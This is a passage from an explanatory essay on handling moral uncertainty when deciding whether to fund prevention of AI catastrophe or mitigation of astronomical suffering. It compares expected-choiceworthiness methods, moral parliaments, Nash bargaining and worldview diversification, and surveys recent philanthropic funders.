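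The donor could face the same conflict between a lexical view about suffering and a view on which any AI catastrophe is infinitely bad. If the two cancelled out, the donor could decide by the finite stakes, but Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* calls it "suspiciously convenient" to assume that chances of infinite value balance exactly in every case. With surreal numbers, a catastrophe and a suffering failure could each score −ω on their respective views. A donor with 3% credence in the lexical view and 2% in the view about catastrophe would then choose prevention, but reducing the 2% to 1% would change the choice to mitigation. The donor's remaining credence would have no influence, and treating the two infinities as equal is a choice of unit.

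Another approach is to maximize the chance of an infinitely good result minus the chance of an infinitely bad one. Baker objects that this rule ignores finite outcomes. It could lead someone to accept near-certain extreme suffering on an enormous scale for a slightly better chance of infinite value, even if they could have a guaranteed astronomical good instead.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest giving each option a pair of scores. The first score decides, and the second only breaks ties. For the donor, there are then two ways to match the symmetric view to the lexical one:

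| View | Prevention | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | (0.05, 1.00) | (0.40, 0) |
| Symmetric, agreeing about suffering | (1.05, 0) | (0.40, 0) |
| Symmetric, agreeing about happiness | (0, 1.05) | (0, 0.40) |

If the symmetric and lexical views agree about suffering, the break-even credence in the lexical view is 65%. If the two views agree about happiness instead, any credence in the lexical view favours mitigation. These results are the limits of the earlier formulas as k grows.

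MacAskill and colleagues recommend dividing credence between the two ways of matching. Doug should then lie if the version of utilitarianism that agrees with the absolute view about lying gets at least 1/99 as much credence as the absolute view. In the donor's less one-sided case, someone with 10% credence in the lexical view should choose prevention only if they have more than about 5.4% credence in the symmetric version that agrees about suffering. The other symmetric version affects only ties, even if the donor has over 80% credence in it.

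Another proposal is to treat absolute views as rankings that don't measure how much better one option is than another. A voting rule could then combine the rankings, perhaps by giving each option a point for every other option it beats. This stops an absolute view from dominating, but the donor must accept that the view contains no information about the size of moral differences. A lexical view about suffering does seem to contain some, since on that view twice as much suffering is twice as bad.

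### Ignoring improbable views

MacAskill and colleagues' main reply to fanaticism is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. For example, nobody should be completely certain that there is no infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too, though they don't think anyone has found a fully satisfactory one. Baker tests this reply and argues that the available solutions either fail or become harder to defend when the uncertainty is moral.

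The simplest solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Baker notes that a person who does this would accept a tiny chance of doom in exchange for a penny. Such rules can also lead people to choose options that are worse in some cases and better in none, or to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The results of a credence cutoff, like those of acting on one's favourite theory, would depend on how the donor divides up moral views. A 2% credence that suffering counts roughly a hundred times as much as happiness would survive a cutoff of 0.1%, but if the donor spread it evenly over 200 exact weights, each would get 0.01% and all would fall below the cutoff. If the donor also applied a cutoff to the probabilities of outcomes, it might exclude the worst s-risks, which DiGiovanni considers much less likely than extinction. That would favour preventing AI catastrophe for reasons unrelated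 to how bad suffering is.

Greaves and Ord agree that some credences are too small to guide decisions. For example, a one in a million chance that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely good shouldn't matter. They compare such cases to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises any reward you name in return for your wallet, so that even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify handing it over. But people sensibly insure their homes against events with a probability well under 1%. Greaves and Ord think the Total View is more like the insurance case, because an honest inquirer should probably give it at least 1% credence. The same could be said of a view that gives suffering a hundredfold weight. At 2% credence, it is already above the break-even point with the shared happiness unit, so ignoring only absurdly small credences would not remove its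 influence.

A related proposal is to exclude only the views we know to be false. Baker replies that we don't know that every absolute view is false, or every amplified version of an ordinary view, on which everything matters more. For example, switching the tenfold view from the shared suffering unit to the shared happiness unit amplifies it ten times. If the symmetric view were amplified a million times, a one-in-200,000 credence in it would outweigh near-certainty in the tenfold view, whichever unit the donor used for that view.

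Greaves and Ord think people can deal with amplified views by giving them very low credence. Baker asks what would justify this, since a view and its amplifications are equally simple, recommend the same actions and give the same explanations. He also argues that if views become fanatical at an exact amplification factor, we can't reliably tell a view at that factor from one just below it, so we don't know that the view at that factor is false. This argument is weaker because it applies only to views near that factor, and the most troublesome views are far beyond it.

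### Limiting the stakes

A donor could instead put an upper limit on how much can be at stake. Baker concludes that some serious moral views have no such limit. Under total utilitarianism, one more happy child adds as much value as the one before, however many children there already are. A donor who replaces this view with a bounded version still has some credence in the original.

The limit could come from the donor's attitude to risk. Baker illustrates this with the function

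U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100),

which barely changes small scores but keeps every result between −100 and 100. Suppose someone is 99.999% sure of a moderate view on which one option scores 10 and another 5. On a fanatical view, which gets the remaining 0.001%, the scores are 5 and 1,000,000. MEC favours the second option by about 15 to 10. After the scores go through the function, the first wins by about 10 to 5.

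This works well in Baker's example, but in the donor's case, with the shared happiness unit, it produces strange results.

| Weight on suffering | Break-even credence without a limit | Break-even credence with Baker's function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.19% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.019% | 99% |

At a weight of 10,000, prevention scores 501 and mitigation 4,000 on the suffering-focused view. The function turns both scores into almost exactly 100, so the difference between them nearly disappears and the choice depends on the symmetric view. A donor who is 98% sure that suffering counts 10,000 times as much as happiness would therefore choose prevention. With a higher limit, the same problem would occur at higher weights.

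Baker makes the same criticism with an example in which one view puts 100,000 at stake and the other 10,000. With 49% credence in the first view and 51% in the second, it seems right to follow the first, but the function reduces both stakes to 100, so the choice follows the second. MacAskill and colleagues add that if value has an upper limit, today's decisions can depend oddly on how much value existed in the past.

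A donor might also be unsure whether caution about moral risk is appropriate, and so whether to use plain MEC or the bounded version. If they weigh the two procedures by their stakes, plain MEC outweighs the bounded version because its stakes have no limit. Baker thinks a defender of the limit could reply that people ought to follow the correct decision theory even if they are unsure what it is, but leaves this reply for others to develop.

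### Equal influence, or no average at all

Normalizing by range or variance also prevents high stakes from dominating. With the three original options and range normalization, the break-even credence stays between about 41% and 50% for any weight on suffering of ten or more. Baker objects that normalization discards too much. In his example, someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a mock religion that advises people to take it easy. Singer's view should have far more influence on how this person spends their money, but normalization gives both views equal weight.

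Makins attributes swamping to taking scores directly from moral theories. If donors instead base the scores on their own desires, a high-stakes view dominates only if they would care enormously about its concerns if it were true. This prevents swamping for donors whose concern has limits, but not for one who would care 1,000 times as much about suffering if the thousandfold view were true.

One possible response is to accept MEC's fanatical conclusions. Baker thinks anyone who did so would have to make studying high-stakes moral theories a top priority, including religious and mystical ones, and live by whichever infinite-stakes theory came out ahead. He finds this so implausible that he considers it a strong reason to favour procedures that don't average at all. Greaves and Ord are more reluctant to abandon averaging, and suggest looking for a change that affects only extreme combinations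 of tiny credence and enormous stakes. Such a change would not solve most of the donor's problem, since a weight of 100 and a credence of 2% are not extreme.

One alternative Baker mentions is to act on one's favourite theory, which avoids fanaticism by ignoring every other view. Another is a moral parliament, which gives the other views some influence but limits it, because a view with 2% of the credence gets only 2% of the delegates, however much is at stake on it.

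## Moral parliaments: voting and bargaining

Nick Bostrom suggested the idea of a moral parliament in 2006 and published a short, informal version in a 2009 blog post, *Moral Uncertainty: Towards a Solution?*. In his version, delegates for the various moral views bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the assembly decides. A donor with 80% credence in the symmetric view and 20% in the tenfold view would imagine 80 delegates for the first and 20 for the second. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) worked the idea out in more detail.

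### Delegates who expect a lottery

Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates out of 100 can ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest "proportional chances voting", in which each delegate has one vote and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. An option with ten votes out of 100 has a 10% chance. Before the vote, the delegates can negotiate and propose new options. Even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority, because each vote for an option the majority hates raises that option's chance of winning.

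In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in a view that also counts vertebrates, 10% in a view that counts all animals and 20% in a strict ban on pork. She would choose the pie, which she would enjoy most, if she followed the theory she finds most likely, and the linguine if she chose the option most likely to be permissible. But 60 of her 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly agree on the curry, though they admit the example isn't detailed enough to prove it.

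A real lottery would sometimes make Kira act on an option that hardly any delegate supported. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes always wins. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so the theory can stipulate that they don't.

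In the worked example, the two views have equal credence and returns grow with the square root of spending. If the delegates make no deal, each side votes for its own ideal budget and expects a coin toss to decide between the two budgets.

| Use of the budget | Value on the symmetric view | Value on the tenfold view |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric view's ideal (87% to prevention) | 1.124 | 0.283 |
| Tenfold view's ideal (12% to prevention) | 0.743 | 0.427 |
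| Coin toss between the two ideals | 0.933 | 0.355 |
| Even split | 1.025 | 0.389 |

The even split is about 10% better than the coin toss on both views, so all the delegates have a reason to vote for it. The gain comes from diminishing returns. At a view's ideal budget, the last pound does equal good in either kind of work, so moving some money away from that budget loses little value on that view and can do much more good on the other.

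Any budget that gives prevention between about 33% and 66% would also be better than the coin toss on both views. Newberry and Ord don't specify which of these budgets the delegates would choose.

If every pound has the same effect, the delegates have nothing to trade. The even split is then worth 0.725 on the symmetric view and 0.275 on the tenfold view, the same as the coin toss. Without a deal, the larger delegation wins the vote and spends the whole budget on the option it prefers. Raising the donor's credence in the tenfold view from 49% to 51% would therefore move all the money from prevention to mitigation, just as it would for a donor acting on their favourite theory.

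### The Nash product

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and treat the choice purely as a negotiation. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people, adjusted for credence. With two views, the solution is the option with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are an option's scores on the two views, and p₁ and p₂ are the credences in those views. The numbers d₁ and d₂ are the scores of the disagreement point, the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. An option qualifies only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on both views.

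Suppose that without an agreement nothing is spent, so d₁ and d₂ are both zero. At 50% credence the two exponents are equal, so we can rank options by multiplying their scores under the two views. The even split scores 1.025 × 0.389, or about 0.40, while each view's ideal budget scores about 0.32. The best budget gives prevention 49.7%. At 20% credence in the tenfold view, its best share rises to about 72%.

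Under the formula, when the two views have equal credence, moving money is an improvement if it raises one view's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. When the symmetric view has 80% of the credence, a 1% change in its gain counts as much as a 4% change in the tenfold view's gain.

Because only percentages matter, the donor doesn't need a common unit. Changing from the shared suffering unit to the shared happiness unit multiplies all the tenfold view's scores by ten. At 50% credence, this multiplies every option's product by the square root of ten, so the ranking doesn't change. Adding a constant to a view's scores has no effect either, because it raises u and d equally. With the two units, MEC gives prevention 69% and 25% at 50% credence, and 83% and 51% at 20% credence. The bargaining result lies between the two MEC figures at each credence.

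Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that Nash used to justify his original solution, which has no credence exponents:

- Rescaling one party's scores doesn't change the outcome.
- No other available option is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties in identical positions get equal results.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

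Variance normalization violates the last condition, but Nash bargaining meets it as long as the disagreement point stays fixed.

### What happens without an agreement

When people negotiate, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. Moral views don't really negotiate, so this "disagreement point" has to be chosen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing one that gives sensible results overall, and they consider several candidates. One is doing nothing. Another is the "anti-utopia point", at which each view gets the score of its worst option. They also consider calculating this point only from options on the "Pareto frontier", where no view can do better without another doing worse. A third candidate is a lottery that picks one view to dictate the choice, with each view's chance equal to its credence. The disagreement point could also be set without using the moral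 views, for example as the option that is best on non-moral grounds.

In the next table, the last two rows are for donors who treat their existing giving as the disagreement point.

| If the delegates fail to agree | Prevention's share, 50% credence in the tenfold view | Prevention's share, 20% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is spent | 50% | 72% |
| Each view gets its lowest score on the Pareto frontier | 50% | 66% |
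| A lottery picks one view's ideal budget | 50% | 74% |
| Everything goes to prevention | 80% | 85% |
| Everything goes to mitigation | 20% | 29% |

At 50% credence, the first three disagreement points give the same result because the two views are in symmetric positions. Each would lose about a third of its best possible score if the other's ideal budget were adopted.

If everything goes to prevention by default, the symmetric view's delegates already have 1.05 out of a possible 1.124 and can hold out for a better deal. The tenfold view's delegates have only 0.15 out of a possible 0.427, so they accept a poor one. Two donors with the same credences and estimates could therefore end up with opposite budgets just because they started with different ones. This is a reason for donors not to use their existing budget as the disagreement point, since that budget isn't evidence about morality.

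The anti-utopia point can also cause problems if it is calculated from every option on the list. Adding the earlier project that nobody would fund, worth 0 on the symmetric view and −1.8 on the tenfold view, lowers the tenfold view's disagreement score from zero to −1.8. That view's delegates then have much more to lose from failing to agree, so prevention's share at 50% credence rises from half to about 77%. Variance normalization gave almost the same result when the list included this project.

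With constant returns, the disagreement point affects whether the donor splits the budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if there are only two options, and each view gets the score of the option it likes less when bargaining fails, the split matches the donor's credences. A donor with 20% credence in the tenfold view would give mitigation 20% of the budget. If nothing is spent when bargaining fails, the donor gives everything to prevention when their credence in the tenfold view is below about 27%, and everything to mitigation when it is above about 72%. At 50%, they split the budget almost evenly.

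### A compromise project

Suppose the delegates can now fund a third option in addition to prevention and mitigation, which is alignment research designed to fail less badly, such as work on shutdown mechanisms for the kinds of AI whose failure would cause the most suffering. If this research received the whole budget, it would be worth 0.80 on the symmetric view and 0.35 on the tenfold view. These figures are invented, like the others in the example. The next table assumes constant returns, 50% credence in each view, and a disagreement point at which nothing is spent.

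| Use of the budget | Symmetric view | Tenfold view | Product of the scores | MEC, shared suffering unit | MEC, shared happiness unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| Mitigation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Half on each | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.74 |
| Compromise project | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.575 | 2.15 |

The compromise project has the highest product, and no mixture of the projects has a higher one. It gets the whole budget whenever the donor's credence in the tenfold view is between about 35% and 78%. Under MEC at 50% credence, however, prevention ranks first when the shared unit is suffering, and mitigation ranks first when it is happiness. The compromise is a close second in both cases.

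Newberry and Ord argue that parliaments are generally better than MEC at finding compromises. On a graph with one view's scores on each axis, options that MEC ranks equally lie on a straight line, so as the credences or the unit change, its recommendation tends to jump from one extreme option to another. MEC never recommends a compromise below the line joining the two extremes, and it recommends one slightly above it only for a narrow range of credences and units. They find this unattractive when each extreme is excellent on one view and barely acceptable on the other.

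Their argument is strongest when the options are indivisible. A donor who can divide money has no reason to fund a project below the line. For example, a project worth 0.70 and 0.27 is worse on both views than splitting the budget equally between prevention and mitigation. The compromise project in the table is well above the line, and MEC would choose it at 50% credence if the tenfold view's scores were multiplied by between 1.25 and 8. The two shared units, at 1 and 10, are just outside this range. MEC can therefore recommend the compromise, but a donor has to justify an intermediate unit first.

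Sometimes dividing resources is worse than either extreme. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, ten giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in separate mineshafts. You can block one shaft completely to save the animals inside, but partly blocking both would kill them all. On one view a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and on the other it counts a quarter as much. Tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block has an expected value of 15 giraffe lives on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both shafts alone saves some animals in each and is worth 16 and 8, so the delegates agree to do that. A donor could face a similar choice if two research projects each needed the full budget to achieve anything.

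### Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool

In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, an online simulation that applies several of these methods to charitable giving. Users fill a parliament with delegates for different worldviews. Each worldview has an attitude to risk and a set of scores between 0 and 1 for how much different things matter, such as animals, future people, and creating good things as opposed to preventing bad ones. The tool includes 19 hypothetical projects, each with a scale, a probability of success or backfire, and a description of the kinds of good it does. Users can edit the worldviews and projects or add their own.

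Users can divide the money by favourite theory, MEC, several kinds of voting, or bargaining. The organisation's guide to these methods, *Metanormative Methods*, explains that by default a project's effect grows with the square root of the money spent on it, as in the worked example. In approval voting, delegates support every budget that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal budget. At 50% credence, the even split would pass because it gives each view about 91% of its best score.

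The tool can represent the basic choice between prevention and mitigation. A user could describe prevention as getting about 95% of its benefits from creating good things and 5% from preventing bad things, and mitigation as only preventing bad things. The symmetric view would give both kinds of benefit a score of 1, while the tenfold view would give 0.1 to creating good things and 1 to preventing bad ones. These settings give the same values as the worked example. However, they also build in the shared suffering unit, because the two views agree about suffering and differ only about happiness. Someone who selected MEC might not realise that they had chosen a unit.

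Futures that are good on one view and bad on another are harder to represent. A score between 0 and 1 can reduce a benefit, even to zero, but can't turn it into a harm. If the good future contains enough suffering to make prevention harmful on the tenfold view, a user would need to give prevention a negative value on that view and a positive value on the symmetric one.

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism community, based on a 2019 survey. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians, who value avoiding suffering but not creating happiness. The delegates divided money among nine projects, including one on AI, one on pandemics and one on public awareness of existential threats.

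- Acting on the favourite theory strongly favoured work against global catastrophes.
- MEC gave money to the AI project and to shrimp welfare.
- Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare.
- Approval voting and bargaining spread the money across several causes, with bargaining spreading it most widely.

None of the nine projects was presented as mitigation, so the results don't show how such a parliament would divide money between the two kinds of AI work. But they show that changing the method can completely change a budget, even with the same delegates and projects. Facts about the projects also mattered a lot. When Rethink Priorities increased the scale of the public awareness project tenfold, both MEC and Nash bargaining favoured it, though approval voting still did not.

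Bargains were fairly rare in the tool. As a rule of thumb, Rethink Priorities expects a compromise only when the shared project is at least half as good as each worldview's favourite, by that worldview's standards. This threshold applies when each side's favourite has no value on the other view. In the worked example, the other side's favourite is worth about 38% as much as a view's own, so a coin toss between the two favourites already gives each view about 69% of its best result. A compromise has to beat that, and the alignment project does, at 76% on the symmetric view and 88% on the tenfold view.

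### Dividing views into parties

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament's decisions, unlike those made by following one's favourite theory, should not depend on how finely a person divides up moral views, because delegates vote as individuals. Ninety utilitarian delegates have 90 votes whether they belong to one party or to ten parties that agree about the choice.

This defence works less well when the parties want different budgets. In the earlier case of 10% credence in the symmetric view and 9% in each of ten weights on suffering, each weight implies a slightly different ideal budget. If all delegates vote for their own ideal and the budget with the most votes wins, the symmetric view's budget wins with ten votes, although the other 90 delegates want budgets close to one another's. Rethink Priorities similarly notes that this kind of voting in its own tool usually gives the same result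 as following the favourite theory. The outcome therefore depends on whether the suffering-focused delegates make a deal before they vote.

The credence-weighted Nash product handles the problem better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that splitting a view into identical copies has no effect, because x^0.2 × x^0.3 = x^0.5. Splitting a view into slightly different versions has only a small effect. If the donor divides 50% credence in the tenfold view equally between a fivefold and a twentyfold view, prevention's share rises from about 50% to 51%.

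Without the exponents, as in Nash's original formula, each party counts equally, however likely the donor thinks it is. Listing the tenfold view twice would then cut prevention's share from 50% to about 37%. Kaczmarek and colleagues use this unweighted formula, but credence still affects the outcome through the disagreement point, because each view starts with a share of the budget proportional to its credence.

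### Threats

In real negotiations, people can improve their position by threatening to make everyone worse off if talks fail. This is worrying in a moral parliament because preventing AI catastrophe can count as harmful under some suffering-focused views. Rethink Priorities asks whether a model should allow one worldview to extort another, and how to rule this out formally, but doesn't answer either question.

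Suppose the good future contains 10 units of suffering and the donor has equal credence in the symmetric view and a view on which only suffering counts. Prevention is worth 0.95 on the symmetric view and −0.05 on the other, while mitigation is worth 0.40 on both. With square-root returns, if nothing is spent when the delegates fail to agree, bargaining still gives prevention about 25% of the budget. The suffering-focused delegates accept this because the other 75% goes to mitigation.

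These delegates could threaten to obstruct safety work if the talks fail. The disagreement point would then fall to −0.50 on the symmetric view and stay at zero on theirs. The symmetric view's delegates would have more to lose if there were no deal, so prevention's share would drop to about 15%, even if nobody carried out the threat.

A donor can reply that the delegates are imaginary, so there is nobody to make the threat, and that a donor who would never obstruct safety work has no reason to include obstruction in the disagreement point. William MacAskill, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, makes a similar point about tactical voting. Only the decision-maker could misrepresent a theory's preferences, and they would be deceiving only themselves.

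This is a good reply for a single donor, but the disagreement point must then meet moral requirements that the bargaining theory doesn't supply. Setting it at "nothing is spent" excludes threats. The anti-utopia point over all options can reintroduce them, because it gives each view the score of its worst option even if no delegate proposes that option. Several donors who pool their money might also face real threats, since each could withdraw or fund opposing work.

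### Indifference to stakes

Bargaining protects against fanaticism, but it can be insensitive to the size of the stakes. Suppose a donor has 2% credence that suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness and 98% credence in the symmetric view. With square-root returns, and "nothing is spent" as the disagreement point, bargaining gives prevention about 85% of the budget. That share is still about 85% if suffering counts 10,000 times as much. MEC with the shared happiness unit gives prevention about 48% in the first case and 2% in the second.

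Many people will prefer the steadier result, but bargaining also ignores differences in stakes that a donor might have good reason to accept. Two donors with the same credences might hold the tenfold view for different reasons, one because they think suffering is especially bad and the other because they doubt the value of creating happiness. The first donor has more at stake on that view, but bargaining gives both the same budget.

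Newberry and Ord reply that when several decisions come before the parliament together, delegates can respond to stakes by giving way on a choice that matters little to them in return for support on one that matters more. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case of this kind from a later version of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's article. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work against extinction. She is split evenly between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters most, and a common-sense view, on which not killing matters most. If she treats the two choices as one decision, the bargaining solution is to let the two die and fund the work against extinction, which follows each view on the choice where it has most at stake. If she takes the choices separately, each ends in a 50–50 lottery.

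Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and they think any way of grouping decisions is arbitrary unless it covers everything a person will ever do. Newberry and Ord acknowledge a similar dilemma. Taking decisions separately can lead to a series of choices that is worse on every view than another available series, but taking them all together is too complicated to be practical. They also note that separate decisions between three or more views can form cycles. They think any method that avoids fanaticism will almost inevitably have some such defect.

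Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person should group together the choices they can make at one time. Jenny can easily make a single plan for the killing and the donation, but nobody can settle every choice in their remaining life today. This gives a donor a reason to plan several years of giving at once instead of calling a new parliament for each grant. The boundary is vague because people differ in how far ahead they can realistically plan, and a donor could reach a different split by planning for ten years instead of one.

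In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of MEC. In the version published in 2024, they found it neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Newberry and Ord think a parliament may be easier to use in practice, because a donor can imagine what delegates would say without first finding a common unit for comparing moral theories. But real political systems differ widely, and designing the ideal moral parliament may be as hard as designing the ideal government.

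### Whether shares should match credences

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that people should divide their spending in proportion to their credences. In their main example, Jane is torn between a moral theory that favours giving to deworming programmes and one that favours local soup kitchens. If she has 60% credence in the first, they think she should give 60% of her money to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. MEC almost never recommends a proportional split. If each charity is five times as good as the other according to the theory that favours it, and the two theories share a scale, MEC recommends giving everything to deworming.

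The credence-weighted Nash product doesn't guarantee that budget shares match credences either. In the worked example, with square-root returns and nothing spent if talks fail, mitigation gets 28% of the budget at 20% credence in the tenfold view, partly because even the symmetric view's delegates want to spend 13% on it. Kaczmarek and colleagues want each view's delegates to start with a proportional share and to depart from it only through a deal that benefits everyone.

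They illustrate this with another version of Jane's problem. She is now evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong, which favours a contraception charity. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the two views value her giving at

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

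If each view's top option gets half the money, the two gifts cancel out and the result scores zero on both views. Giving everything to malaria nets scores 3 on both. The nets are not the best use of the money on either view, but giving them all of it maximises the Nash product.

A critic might say that a theory of moral uncertainty should explain why proportional shares are right rather than assume them. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, credence determines bargaining power, and there is no obvious reason it should also determine who owns the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that their approach has other advantages, such as avoiding fanaticism and not needing a common unit. The credence-weighted Nash product shares both advantages, so they don't by themselves support proportional ownership.

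Proportional shares also need a different interpretation when the resource can't be divided, as when someone is choosing one full-time job. Kaczmarek and colleagues then give each view a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to its credence, and let the delegates make deals before the draw. If the delegates can't agree on an option, the person can either hold the lottery or choose the option most likely to win it. Not all three philosophers find real randomization acceptable. With 80% credence in the symmetric view and no compromise job available, holding the lottery would give a 20% chance of a career in mitigation, while choosing the most likely winner would always lead to a career in prevention.

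## Separate budgets for each view, and trade between them

A donor who wants spending to match their credence in each moral view can give each view its own budget instead of imagining delegates. Someone then spends each budget as a person certain of that view would. Large funders have done something similar for years under the name "worldview diversification". The method is easy to use, but it can waste money if the people managing the budgets never trade with each other.

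### Karnofsky's case for diversification

Karnofsky explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) why Open Philanthropy, the funder he co-founded, supported several very different causes. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview can combine moral claims, factual claims and opinions about method, so it is broader than a moral view.

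Karnofsky began with the case against diversifying. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that its top malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy's rough figures implied that campaigns against cages could, for about one cent, benefit hens as much as an extra year of life would. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a human's, but no good if chickens can't suffer in a way that matters. It would be a coincidence if both did about the same amount of good per dollar, so a funder seems to have reason to put everything behind its best guess.

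Karnofsky gave two reasons not to spend the whole budget on the worldview that looks best. He thought that further reflection could make any of several worldviews look best, and that returns diminish quickly in fields like farm animal welfare and AI risk, where giving ten times as much might achieve only twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does an amount of good X when spent on any of nine of them and 5X when spent on the best one. If ten times the money does twice the good, spending the whole budget on the best one does 10X. Spreading the money evenly over all ten does 5X + 9X = 14X.

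The worked example uses a square-root model, in which ten times the money achieves about 3.2 times as much. Karnofsky's figure implies that returns diminish faster, which would make the splits more even. A donor certain of the symmetric view would give mitigation about 20% of the budget instead of 13%, and a donor certain of the tenfold view would give prevention about 20% instead of 12%.

The calculation with ten worldviews assumes that all ten have fairly similar expected value, measured in the same unit. Karnofsky doubted that such a unit always exists, so he added an argument that doesn't need one. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will become rich might agree that whoever does will put some money into the others' causes, up to the point where returns diminish.

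Suppose the two people in the worked example with square-root returns agree to split the budget evenly. If the symmetric person becomes rich and keeps the agreement, they achieve about 9% less by their own standards than they could have. If the other person becomes rich, the symmetric person gains about 38%. The figures are almost the same for someone with the tenfold view, so both have reason to sign if they are equally likely to become rich. With constant returns, the possible gain and loss are equal, so neither gains on average from the agreement.

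Diversification also lets a funder move money quickly if it changes its mind, because it has already built up staff and knowledge in each field. This matters for mitigation because the field is so small. A donor whose credence in a suffering-focused view rose from 20% to 60% over ten years could not spend a large sum well if nobody had trained researchers in the meantime. Karnofsky didn't say how large each worldview's share should be.

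### Open Philanthropy's budget buckets

In 2018 Open Philanthropy described a tentative plan to set the shares by dividing its capital into "buckets", each with its own standards for judging grants. It named three main worldviews. One is based on grants' effects on the long-term future. The other two are based on nearer-term effects and differ over whether to count animals. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of all capital for long-term causes and about 10% for straightforward charity such as GiveWell's recommendations.

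Part of the reason was the problem of choosing a common unit. If a funder unsure whether chickens matter holds the value of a human life constant across views, even a modest credence in the view that counts animals sends much of the near-term money to animals. If it instead holds the value of a chicken's life constant, nearly all the money goes to humans. Open Philanthropy found it more natural to hold the human value constant but knew of no clear principle for doing so.

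It wanted some coordination between the buckets. Under its "outlier opportunities" principle, a funder should give up an ordinary amount of good as judged by one worldview to do an unusually large amount as judged by another. In its example, cage-free campaigns look 2,500 times as cost-effective as the best ordinary charities for humans, and the funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that is 1,000 times as cost-effective as those charities. By the common measure, the treatment is less than half as cost-effective as the campaigns, but the principle favours funding it because it is so exceptional under the worldview that counts only humans.

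None of the three worldviews was suffering-focused. The long-term bucket could fund mitigation, since avoiding astronomical suffering improves long-term outcomes on almost any view, but mitigation would have to compete with prevention for that money.

### Funders in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy now operates as Coefficient Giving. The press release *Coefficient Giving Launches $200 Million* reports more than $5 billion in grants since 2014, across more than a dozen cause areas. Coefficient Giving also runs funds that pool money from several donors. Its partner Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who gave away more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The largest share of the couple's giving so far has gone to global health. That doesn't fit the 2018 expectation that long-term causes would get at least half,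 though the couple's total includes giving from before 2018.

The health budget has since grown. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. Coefficient Giving also funds AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a $36 million grant to the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

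Coefficient Giving's description of its work by cause area doesn't show whether a suffering-focused view guides any of its spending. The clearest example of a budget for suffering-focused work is the Center on Long-Term Risk's much smaller fund, which lists 46 past grants. Two grants from early 2026 were £1,200 for research on interactions between advanced AI agents and $5,000 for modelling the conditions required for certain harmful scenarios.

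The wiki entry *Macroscopic Ventures* describes a larger funder, a nonprofit of that name that gave about $30 million in 2025. It tries to prevent conflict involving AI, prevent malevolent people from misusing AI, and improve the welfare of AI systems. All three could reduce s-risks, and it has previously funded the Center on Long-Term Risk. But the entry presents the work on conflict and misuse as a way to reduce existential risk, so its spending is not clearly a budget for a suffering-focused view.

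In August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund, a familiar option for small donors, announced that it would close. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says the fund is closing because many other funders now support AI safety, its managers have other work they consider more valuable, and unusual grants had become legally awkward. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and other long-term projects, and about $0.9 million will seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

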